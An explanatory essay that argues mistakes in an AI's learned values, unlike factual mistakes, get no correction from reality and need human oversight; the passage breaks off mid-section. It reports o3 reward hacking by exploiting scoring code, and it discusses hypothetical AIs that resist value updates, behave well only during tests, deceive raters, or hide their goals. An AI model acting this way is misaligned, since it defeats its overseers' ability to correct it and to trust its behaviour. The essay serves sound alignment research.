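# Why errors in learned values lack the external feedback that corrects errors in world models

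## What world models, value models and deference are

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on someone's behalf has to learn how the world works and what that person wants, and it can get either one wrong. When it is wrong about the world, its predictions tend to fail, and it can use those failures to correct itself. According to one argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, mistakes about what people want lack this kind of correction. A system could predict everything else well and keep misjudging people's wishes until people correct it. If the argument is sound, such a system might also have a lasting reason to accept human oversight.

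A household assistant that monitors train times and wakes its owner might have the wrong departure time for her morning train, 7:50 instead of 7:40. She reaches the platform at 7:45 and finds it empty. Even if she doesn't complain, the assistant can detect the error from the live departure board, from her message asking about the next train, or from her phone's location, which is still the station at eight o'clock.

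Now suppose that the assistant has the timetable right but believes that its owner doesn't mind a call at 5:30 to hear that her train is cancelled. She minds a lot. The assistant calls, and she gets up, catches a different train and arrives at work on time, all as it predicted. Neither the departure board nor the clock shows whether she would rather have slept. The assistant discovers its error if she grumbles, switches the alerts off, or answers truthfully when it asks. If she is too polite to grumble, or assumes the alerts can't be switched off, the assistant may never discover it.

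### How prediction error corrects a world model

A world model is what an AI has learned about how the world is and what its actions will cause. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in physical surroundings, defines a world model by its function, which is to take the history of events so far, and optionally a planned series of actions, and predict how the relevant parts of the environment may change. This definition does not require a separate component called a world model, so the assistant's timetable, its estimate of the walk to the station and its expectation that a ringing phone wakes people all belong to its world model, wherever the software stores them.

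Prediction error is the gap between what a model led one to expect and what one then observed. Learning from it is a cycle of predicting, observing and adjusting. Say the assistant expects the walk to the station to take 10 minutes and it takes 16. The error is 6 minutes. A simple learning rule moves the estimate by some fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + fraction × (observed − predicted)

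If the fraction is one half, the estimate rises to 13 minutes. If the walk takes 16 minutes again the next day, the error is 3 and the estimate rises to 14.5. As the estimate approaches 16, the errors and adjustments shrink. Neuroscientists dispute how brains compute such errors, but according to the review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, they broadly agree that these errors drive learning, and the same principle is central to AI.

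Some systems revise whole hypotheses in this way. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model. When an outcome contradicts the agent's prediction, the agent proposes falsifiable hypotheses about how its surroundings work, tests them with controlled experiments and revises a stored set of beliefs. The language model does not change, so all the learning takes place in the world model attached to it.

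A *reward* prediction error is the difference between the reward that an animal or machine received and the reward it predicted. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* reviews experiments on awake monkeys which showed that short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons track this difference. A reward has to be unexpected to teach the animal anything, and the name is misleading because what the animal learns is to predict rewards better. A monkey that expected juice and got none will expect less juice next time, but the signal doesn't indicate whether juice was worth wanting. Likewise, an assistant that earns points for every train its owner catches will get better at predicting its points, but it won't learn from those errors whether trains are the right thing to count.

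### Two meanings of "learned values"

"Learned values" can mean either what an AI believes people want or what the AI itself pursues. The argument about feedback leads to different conclusions for each, so they need separate names.

An AI's value model is its set of learned beliefs about what people want or would approve of. A belief such as "the owner doesn't mind a call at 5:30" is true or false, just as "the train leaves at 7:50" is, and one can in principle test it by asking the owner or watching what she does. An AI's operative values are the goals that drive its choices. They are not beliefs, and they may differ from its value model.

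Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is the way one believes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way one desires. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the contrast with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, summarises her point by saying that if the list and the basket don't match, the detective changes his list and the shopper changes the contents of his basket.

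A value model works like the detective's list, and operative values work like the shopper's. Suppose the assistant's goal is for its owner to catch her train, and she misses it. The missed train is a reason to ring earlier tomorrow, but not to care less about her catching it. Operative values can be harmful, or very different from what the developer intended, but no observation can show them to be false. An "error" in the value model is therefore a false belief about people, while an "error" in the operative values is a mismatch with what people want.

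A single system's value model can also differ from the values it acts on. If the assistant's operative value is to do whatever its owner wants, it acts on its value model, and correcting that model corrects its conduct. If its training instead rewarded punctuality, it may correctly believe that she hates the calls and still ring at 5:30. Better information about her would not help. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page on AI risk, claims more generally that an AI can understand a moral precept without being motivated to act on it.

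Tests of real systems have found evidence of such a gap. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the code that scored them. When the testers asked whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended, which looks more like a mistake in its value model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the gap in newer models too. These models often acted in ways that they called harmful when asked separately.

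*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this with 3,000 everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. Four language models were told to pick which of four actions best expressed a named value, such as security or benevolence. They succeeded about 89% of the time, so they could recognise values in action. Yet across ten models, the values a model professed on a questionnaire correlated only weakly (0.32) with the values its choices in the dilemmas expressed. The correlation for human participants was only slightly higher, at 0.41, so the inconsistency is not peculiar to machines. METR's result is more direct evidence, because it compares a model's conduct with its own judgement of what a user wanted. The questionnaire recorded what the models professed about themselves, which is not quite the same as their beliefs about people.

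### How an AI learns what people want

Researchers represent what someone wants with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward function encodes the desired outcome as a number, and the agent learns by improving its decision rule to make that number as high as possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes the designer's true preferences as *r\** and notes that they are too complex to specify exactly, so in practice the agent optimises a proxy, *r̂*, which only approximates them. For the household assistant, *r\** would score a morning by everything its owner cares about, including her sleep, while *r̂* might count only the trains she catches.

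Since nobody can write *r\** down in full, an AI has to learn about it from evidence. One source of evidence is behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI observes what a person does and works backwards to the reward function that would make those actions sensible. In its Bayesian form the calculation is

P(reward function | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward function) × P(reward function)

where the last term is how plausible the reward function was beforehand. The term in the middle needs an account of how people turn their wishes into actions, and that account is often wrong. A model is misspecified when its range of hypotheses does not include the truth. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on this method, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An AI that assumes people have full knowledge of their situation has no room for the hypothesis "she thought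 it was open", and will conclude that she wanted a walk.

They also ran the inference on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it. Given the same behaviour, a model that also allowed for the human tendency to give too much weight to immediate unpleasantness never assigned that a high probability.

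More data does not always help, and good predictions are no guarantee either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A system that takes the person to enjoy boring jobs will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. It would slip up if a short cut to the goal appeared, as the essay grants. Its harder case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, although he may place no value on smoking. A theory that Bob values smoking predicts him accurately across a wide range of situations. (Misspecification is a different problem from unidentifiability, where different values predict exactly the same data and no amount of it can decide between them.)

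Ratings are another source, and for language models a very influential one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a system with several stages. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model on these comparisons, that is, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

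P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Finally, the developers train the language model itself to produce answers that score highly, and penalize it for drifting too far from the model they started with.

This procedure involves both kinds of learned values. The reward model makes predictions about people, and new ratings can show that those predictions are wrong. The last stage shapes the language model's behaviour, and so its operative values. An error in the reward model can carry over into that behaviour, and new ratings will not correct it there unless someone retrains the language model.

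Developers can also write down what they want. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model judges and revises answers using a list of written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings. METR mentions the method alongside human feedback as a way to train models to comply with developers and users. Written principles still need interpretation. "Respect the owner's rest" does not settle whether a cancelled train justifies a call at 5:30, so an assistant could faithfully apply the rule as it understands it and still misjudge what she wants.

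### Deference

Deference means letting a human approve, correct or stop an action. The assistant defers if it asks its owner in the evening whether to wake them if the train is cancelled, and then does what the owner says.

An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them. Suppose the assistant's only goal is its owner's good, and it thinks there is a 70% chance she would welcome the call. A welcome call is worth 2 points to her, an unwelcome one −3, and no call 0. Calling without asking is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points on average. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, because she will refuse whenever the call would be unwelcome. The assistant therefore gains 0.9 points on average by letting her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for a machine that can act, switch itself off or let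 a human decide.

This reason to defer applies only to an AI whose operative values are to serve the person. An assistant that only wants trains to be caught gains nothing from her veto. The reason also depends on her choosing fairly well by her own standards, since a careless "no" would prevent a call she needed. And it weakens as the assistant becomes more confident that she would welcome the call. At 99% confidence, asking gains only 0.03 points, and at full certainty it gains nothing, even if the certainty is unjustified.

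Two questions remain open. The first is whether the asymmetry of feedback between world models and value models exists, given that a person's reactions are also events in the world, which an AI can predict wrongly and learn from. The second is whether the asymmetry, if it exists, makes human oversight informative permanently or only until the AI has learned whatever people can teach it.

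## The argument that reality corrects beliefs but not values

The claim that only people correct an AI's mistakes about values rests on four premises.

1. Beliefs about the world yield predictions, and false beliefs sooner or later yield predictions that fail.
2. A failed prediction costs an agent something by its own lights, whatever its goals are, so the agent has a reason to find and fix the false belief.
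3. Wrong values yield no failed predictions, except about people.
4. An agent judges any change to its values by the values it already has.

If all four hold, an AI will correct its errors about trains, physics and medicine as it grows more capable, but will keep its errors about values until someone intervenes.

These premises apply differently to the value model and to operative values. Errors in the value model lead to failed predictions about people and little else, while errors in operative values lead to no failed predictions. The premise about judging changes applies only to operative values, because an assistant that wants to serve its owner has no more motive to protect a false belief about what she likes than to protect a wrong timetable.

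### Where the argument comes from

An early statement of this argument is Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The title refers to a property that can take several settings, where an AI able to rewrite itself would, other things being equal, choose only redesigns that preserve the setting it already has. Goals are the standard example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would kill after taking it, and he doesn't want people to die. For the same reason, a machine that wants only to make paperclips would refuse to become kind.

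Arbital draws a practical conclusion. If an AI struggles with general relativity, loses to people at poker or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, its designers can expect the fault to disappear as the AI improves itself, without any work aimed at that fault. They can't expect this if the AI wants paperclips instead of human flourishing. (The entry extends the point to decision theories and prior probabilities, so it doesn't apply to goals alone.)

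Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related claim about training in point 21 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that questions such as what the environment is like, or which outputs will have which effects, have something like a single answer, and that a simple training process pushes a system towards it. When the system has a wrong belief, in his words, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers to reduce its errors, can also repair a faulty way of forming beliefs.

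Goals have no single answer of this kind. Many different goals are stable once an agent reflects on them, and training does not penalise a goal that produces the right behaviour on the tested cases and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes that once an AI's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training, they generalise further than its alignment does. In the next point on the list, he adds that a fairly simple core structure explains why intelligence works in so many fields, whereas alignment has no comparable core for training to find.

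Arbital's entry is about whether an agent will correct itself, while point 21 is mostly about whether training will correct it. An objection can therefore refute one version of the argument without refuting the other.

### What a false belief costs

Bushnaq's *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at Goodfire AI in August 2026, describes how an AI might repair its own abilities. Suppose the answers to logarithm problems in a model's training data nearly always began with a 2, so the model learned to calculate logarithms but also to start its answers with a 2. It might then give the base-10 logarithm of 5,000 as 2.699 instead of 3.699. Since 10 to the power of 2.699 is 500, whatever the model builds on this answer will be off by a factor of ten. Code that relies on it fails, or models a suspension bridge in a storm badly. The model looks for the fault, traces it to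 the logarithm and tries again without the habit, and its trainers have to do very little.

This repair works whatever the model's goal is. An assistant that cares only about punctuality and one that also cares about its owner's sleep both do worse by their own standards if they have the wrong departure time. Bushnaq makes a similar point about training. If developers meant to have a model memorise weather data but trained it on the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it wouldn't learn the weather data, but it would still know more than before. Almost any training task rewards clearer thinking, so developers can get the task wrong and still end up with a more capable model.

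Both premises about belief need some qualification. Observation tests a belief only if the agent uses it to predict something, so some factual errors go untested. Noticing a failure is also easier than finding the belief responsible for it. Bushnaq adds that a flaw can be too large for the model to repair if it prevents the model from thinking clearly enough to see what is going wrong. Still, both premises are plausible as claims about what tends to happen, and most of the dispute is about values.

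### Why wrong values cause no comparable failures

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 had shown human values to be easier to specify than MIRI's researchers once suggested. In a 2023 discussion under the essay, a defender of MIRI's position replied that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that makes an AI worse at biochemistry will probably make it worse at economics too, but caring less about human welfare need not make it worse at either.

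When a critic challenged this claim, the defender gave three senses in which it was true. The defender illustrated them with an imaginary AI whose developers want it to have many skills, including playing Atari games, and one goal, to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe.

- **A different goal can produce the same behaviour.** Suppose the AI instead comes to want as many digits of pi as possible, and believes that making diamonds is the best way to get them, perhaps because it has inferred that its programmer wants diamonds. Nothing selects against this AI in favour of the intended one.
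- **Skills improve together, but they don't bring the goal with them.** Whatever makes the AI better at some Atari games will tend to make it better at others. It won't tend to make the AI care more about diamonds.
- **Half a goal doesn't attract the other half.** An AI that has come to like carbon atoms a lot is under no extra pressure to want them in the form of diamond. An AI with half the skills it needs has a reason to acquire the rest.

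All three concern operative values. Like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, operative values can't be false, so the premise that errors in values don't cause failed predictions is nearly true of them by definition.

The premise makes an exception for people because of the value model, and the size of that exception depends on how reliable people's reactions are. *AGI Ruin* warns elsewhere that human raters make systematic errors and that a system can earn high ratings by deceiving them.

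### Whether training can supply the correction

The critic objected that the asymmetry depends on how developers choose to train. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures its errors on the training examples, and developers decide what goes into that number. Suppose that examples of good conduct make up half of the training set and half of every test set. In simplified form,

total loss = ½ × loss on facts + ½ × loss on conduct

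Gradient descent reduces the total loss, and errors in conduct add to that loss just as errors about physics do. On this view, reality "bites back" against wrong preferences as strongly as against wrong facts, so developers should expect the model to learn to act in ways they like.

This describes training correctly, but the conduct half of the loss exists only because people wrote or judged the examples, so it falls under the exception for people. It also scores what a model does, and different goals can lead to the same actions. If pleasing the owner and helping her never conflict in 1,000 examples, a model that aims to please and a model that aims to help will get the same score on all of them, and the loss will not favour the one that aims to help.

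Gaps in the examples can also leave factual errors in place. A model that learned the timetable only from weekdays may have the wrong time for Sundays. But the two kinds of error differ once the model is in use. When the owner misses her train on the first Sunday, the assistant has a reason to correct the timetable whether it aims to please her or to help her. If pleasing her would harm her, an assistant that aims to please will still please her, and by its own standards it will have made no mistake. Someone else has to notice the harm and retrain the model.

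The critic also argued that training pushes a model that has learned part of a goal towards learning the rest. As the model improves, its remaining mistakes become more specific, and so does the feedback. A model that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned that it may lie to Nazis, will lose points for that gap. Simulated robots similarly learn to stumble forward before they learn to walk cleanly. This fairly describes what attentive trainers can achieve, but the correction comes from the trainers and stops when they can no longer recognise a mistake.

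Bushnaq thinks training can also push values in the wrong direction. An AI with something like human empathy might spend part of its effort wondering whether solving endless mathematics problems is the best way to do good, or it might decline to tell its graders what they most want to hear. An AI with a stranger goal that suited the scoring better would outperform it, so training would favour that goal. Bushnaq's examples are invented and come with no measurements, so they show one way feedback on values can mislead but not how often this happens.

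A third participant in the 2023 discussion observed that reality includes other agents, who may destroy or modify an AI whose goals threaten them. This gives the AI a reason to care how they will react, but it can behave acceptably or hide what it wants without changing its goal.

### How an agent judges changes to its own values

Gandhi's refusal of the pill can be written as a comparison. Let U be the way an agent currently scores outcomes, and U′ a proposed replacement. The agent has a reason to accept the replacement only if

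E[U | its future self pursues U′] > E[U | its future self pursues U]

where E stands for the expected score. U appears on both sides because the agent has no other standard to use. A future self that pursues U, and is just as capable, will normally do at least as well on U as one that pursues something else, so the agent normally refuses.

Suppose an assistant values only the number of trains its owner catches, and expects her to catch 20 in the next 20 working days. An update would make it value her sleep too. It would then skip some early wake-up calls, and she would catch 19. Her extra sleep may be worth far more to her than one train, but the assistant counts only trains, so it prefers not to be updated. If she would delete it for refusing, it would expect 19 trains with the update and none without it, so it would accept, but only for the sake of the trains and only because a person intervened.

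Some goals are exceptions because they are about values themselves. For example, an agent that wants its preferences to move closer to someone else's would take a pill that had this effect.

Bushnaq gives an example of a flaw that training might leave in a model's values. Trainers try to teach a model to value niceness, but their ratings slightly favour flattery. The model ends up valuing things that seem nice and also, when it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. Later it notices this second desire in its own behaviour. When it was wrong about logarithms, it could correct itself because its code failed, but it has no such external standard for correcting its desires. Depending on what else it values at the time, it may decide that it dislikes being a flatterer, but it may just as easily decide that it dislikes being nice, or blend the two desires into a new trait.

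So the premise allows an agent's values to change, even a great deal. Byrnes (2025) points out in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that people take Ozempic because they don't like their hunger and Adderall because they don't like how their attention works. They are judging one drive by their other drives. An agent with conflicting desires may well revise some of them, but the changes won't necessarily move it towards what its makers intended.

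The same mechanism would protect good goals. Gandhi keeps his aversion to killing, and an AI that wanted to do as its owner wished would keep that desire and treat her complaints as information about how to satisfy it. Its value model would then improve much as its timetable does. Bushnaq grants this but adds that someone must first give the AI that desire, cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's decisions.

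Developers can retrain an AI even if this conflicts with its current goals. Its preference for keeping those goals protects them only if the AI can influence how it is changed, for instance by modifying itself or by behaving well only during tests.

### The comparison with human evolution

Natural selection is the main real-world example in this debate. It shaped human ancestors only for relative success in passing on their genes. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky notes that humans eventually became able to land on the Moon, while their goals were no longer closely tied to passing on their genes.

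Bushnaq compares two leftovers from the ancestral environment. A surge of adrenaline helps when meeting a tiger but hinders when taking a mathematics test. People who know this try to stay calm, because they want to do well on the test. Sexual desire used to lead to children, but since the invention of condoms it often doesn't. People know this too, but few see it as a fault to correct. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a similar observation from MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not start to find contraception abhorrent.

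This is good evidence that an agent can understand the process that shaped it and have no desire to pursue that process's target. It is weaker evidence about what training does to an AI. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), rejects the inference from evolution to a similar leap in AI, in which a trained system would gain abilities much faster than training can instil them. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from the likely training of advanced AI to support detailed lessons, and uses a fictional designer in place of evolution.

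In a thought experiment, a demigod named Ev designs human brains 100,000 years ago and wants each person to be about as successful as possible at passing on genes. She gives people drives such as hunger, an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, tests the design in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. Hardly anyone is offering their life savings to become a sperm donor, even though donating could pass on their genes. The drives still work, but people have invented options she never considered, and she had found no way to make them want her actual goal.

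Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, as Byrnes summarises them, argue that Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may yet spread through the universe. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional and can be given any final goal, so the question of whether she would be satisfied has no answer. She would certainly be surprised, and AI developers might be too. But Ev spent 100,000 years on Mount Olympus without intervening, whereas developers can watch their systems far more closely and correct them along the way.

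### Whether values are easier to learn than skills

Beren Millidge disagrees with Yudkowsky and argues, in a 2024 essay that Byrnes reviews, that alignment probably carries over further than capabilities do. The main reason is that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and people can say whether a situation would be good long before they know how to bring it about. Children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they are good at getting it. Byrnes gives the example of firmly opposing a super-plague despite having no idea how to make one.

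Millidge finds the same pattern in AI. A reward model is often a small addition to a much larger language model, which suggests that predicting human judgements is relatively easy. People discuss their values constantly, so ordinary training text contains plenty of data about them. An AI that is unsure whether something is good can also assume it is bad, usually with little harm, whereas uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to work around.

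Most of this argument concerns the AI's model of human values, and on that point it is persuasive. If evidence about human values is abundant, an AI may learn to predict people's judgements well without anyone correcting it case by case. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* makes a similar argument about GPT-4, which could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, but stresses that this does not show GPT-4 cares about the difference. Millidge also admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in systems that act partly from trained habit instead of explicit planning, and warns that a system which optimises directly against its reward model may exploit that model's errors. In METR's tests, o3 sometimes cheated despite knowing what the user intended.

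Byrnes traces much of the remaining disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. The optimists picture an AI that can ask a person about an unfamiliar option, and the person will have an opinion even if they could never have thought of the option themselves. The pessimists picture an AI that repeatedly produces new ideas, selects the ones that work and builds on them, with nobody following closely. Each round gives it options that its trainers never considered. It can use experiments and logic to find out which of its ideas are true, but it has no equivalent test for which of them are good.

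In early 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available models could not yet run this cycle by themselves to any significant degree, though later progress has made that judgement out of date. Byrnes expected developers to build AIs that could, and doubted that people would remain involved at every step. For that reason Byrnes leaned towards pessimism. An AI motivated to be obedient might stay that way through many rounds of discovery, or that motivation might break down as the AI's concepts and options changed. Byrnes knew of no historical precedent that would settle the matter, since Ev never managed to give people her own goal.

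The optimists' case is therefore strongest where people still see and judge what the AI does, because their corrections can improve its value model and, through retraining, its operative values. An AI that works for long periods without this oversight will keep learning about the world, and if its goal is mistaken, it will use what it learns to pursue that goal.

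## What mathematics shows about inferring values from behaviour

An AI can learn what people value from plentiful evidence about them, of the kind Millidge points to, only if different accounts of their values predict different behaviour. Sometimes the accounts predict the same behaviour, and an AI could predict everything a person does, in every situation, and still be unable to work out what she wants.

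### When more data settles a question

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. An observer starts with even odds between the true hypothesis (0.6) and the hypothesis that the coin is fair (0.5). By Bayes' rule, each flip multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the result. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In logarithms, the average gain per flip is

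0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 nats

A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The expected log odds are about 2 nats (roughly 7 to 1) after 100 flips and about 20 nats (roughly 550 million to 1) after 1,000.

The same calculation applies to a person instead of a coin, with two accounts of what she values as the hypotheses. If both accounts give the same probability to everything she does, each observation multiplies the odds by 1 and adds 0 nats of evidence. An AI that starts with even odds will keep them forever, and one that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the wrong account will stay there, because it makes no prediction errors that could correct it.

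It matters which account is right, because two accounts of a person can agree about everything she does and still call for opposite ways of helping her. In physics, by contrast, if two theories predict the same result for every possible test, engineers will build the same bridge whichever theory they accept.

### Rational and anti-rational accounts of the same person

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such pairs of accounts always exist. They treat behaviour as the product of two things that nobody can observe directly. One is the person's reward function R. The other is her planner p, which covers all her reasoning, biases and mistakes, and turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule that gives her action in every situation:

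π = p(R)

They assume that the AI already knows π completely and knows how the environment works, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. Its only remaining task is to split π into p and R.

For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If p always picks the action with the highest score, −p always picks the one with the lowest. Now combine the opposite planner with the opposite reward function:

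(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Someone who rationally pursues R acts exactly like someone who wants the reverse, −R, and always chooses the option she values least, because the two minus signs cancel.

In the household assistant example, the owner gets up when the assistant calls at 5:30, although she could stay in bed. At least three explanations fit her behaviour.

| Account | How she chooses | Value of getting up | Value of staying in bed | Predicted action |
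|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the highest score | 1 | 0 | Gets up |
| Anti-rational | Takes the lowest score | −1 | 0 | Gets up |
| Indifferent | Gets up whatever the scores are | 0 | 0 | Gets up |

A helpful assistant should call her if the rational account is true and let her sleep if the anti-rational one is. Under the indifferent account, what the assistant does makes no difference to her.

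The proof still applies if the assistant asks her, because the policy π covers every situation, including that one. If she answers "I like the calls", the anti-rational account explains that answer too, as another choice that works against her. Her answer is good evidence only if the assistant assumes that people usually say what they mean.

The indifferent account generalises to any behaviour and any reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour will connect the two. Without an assumption about the planner, the AI therefore cannot rule out any reward function. This result is a "no free lunch" theorem, the usual name for a proof that a method cannot succeed without assumptions.

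This ignorance can lead an AI to choose a bad policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how bad by regret, which is how much worse the policy scores than the best possible one. They apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. With two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, the largest regret is 2. An AI that can't tell which is which can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin, which gives an expected regret of 1.

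### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists routinely face several theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simplest. The anti-rational account looks contrived, so one might hope to reject it on the same grounds.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler accounts of behaviour barely helps to distinguish a rational account from an anti-rational one. In the rational account, an agent acts to satisfy its values. In the anti-rational account, it has the opposite values and acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to a program for the rational account turns it into one for the anti-rational account, so the two programs have almost the same length.

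A realistic account of a person is more complex than the three accounts in the table. Any account that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three in the table come close to that minimum, since each takes her behaviour as given and adds a line or two. A realistic account must also include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what people want from such mistakes must contain a lot of this kind of detail.

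Two parts of this argument are weaker than the proof about minus signs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann can rule out such languages only by calling them unreasonable. Their claim that realistic accounts are complex is also a conjecture, supported by the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple one. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't change the result.

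The ambiguity also arises between explanations that are both believable, not only when one of them is that people are anti-rational, which nobody seriously believes of their neighbours. Suppose a poker player holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house that only four tens can beat. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the four tens. She is rational under both explanations, but they give her exactly opposite reward functions and different ways of estimating his hand.

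### Which ambiguities are harmless

Some differences between reward functions don't matter. If the assistant multiplies all of its owner's scores by ten, or adds five to each, it will still rank her options in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which changes preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. These are multiplying by a positive number and two other kinds of change.

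The first is potential shaping, which attaches an arbitrary score Φ to every situation:

new R = old R + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Here γ is the discount rate, the weight a person gives to the next step relative to this one. Over a whole sequence of steps, each later situation's score is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting point's score remains. All plans from that point therefore gain or lose the same amount.

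The other change moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the owner's bus has a free seat half the time. She might value a seat at 2 and standing at 0, or she might value both at 1. The bus is worth 1 on average either way, so she will walk if walking is worth 1.4. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and for now the difference doesn't affect which choice is best for her.

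Then the company adds buses, and a seat is free 90% of the time. If she cares about seats, the bus is now worth 1.8 and she should take it. If she doesn't, the bus is still worth 1. An ambiguity that was harmless in the old environment now affects which advice is right.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that economists have studied this problem for decades. In the standard model, people choose better options more often, with some randomness. Two reward functions then lead to identical behaviour in an environment if and only if they differ by a form of potential shaping, so no amount of data from that environment can distinguish them. Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. However, the result assumes the planner is known, which excludes the anti-rational account.

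An AI can be quite wrong about how randomly people choose without changing the order of the rewards it infers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short derivation showing why. If the AI believes that people choose half as consistently as they really do, it infers rewards that are twice as large. A negative scaling factor would reverse their order, and only the assumption that people tend to choose what they like rules that out.

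### Accurate predictions and hidden variables

In the proofs so far, the rival accounts make exactly the same predictions. In practice, their predictions usually differ somewhat, so one account can fit the data better than another, but the account that fits better may still be wrong.

Steinhardt and Evans explain that machine learning is good at improving accuracy on signals a system can observe, such as clicks or movements, but offers far less assurance about variables the system never observes, which always include a person's values. A large change in the hidden part of a model may change its predictions only slightly.

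In the example of the 99-day boring job, the false theory that the person enjoys the work is wrong only on day 100, so it is 99% accurate. A theory that correctly identifies the person's goal but expects them to reach it on day 97 is wrong on both day 97 and day 100, so it is only 98% accurate. More projects of the same kind would strengthen the case for the false theory, whereas more coin flips strengthened the case for the true one.

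Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable, but not reliable, to expect that someone who understands another person's goal will better predict many small details, such as which parts of the job get the most care. For example, linguists had good grounds to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet for years simple models that treated a sentence as a chain of words predicted text better than models built on trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a system could concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function. That would help, but someone has to decide which predictions those are.

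Even calling behaviour an "action" involves assumptions. Suppose an AI learns from a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind, which the video doesn't record. Similarly, an AI that watches someone repeatedly forget a password may conclude that the person likes resetting passwords.

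### How much a small modelling error can cost

Every model of human behaviour has some errors, so it matters in practice whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the values inferred from it. Two groups have studied this and reached rather different conclusions.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach pessimistic conclusions in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

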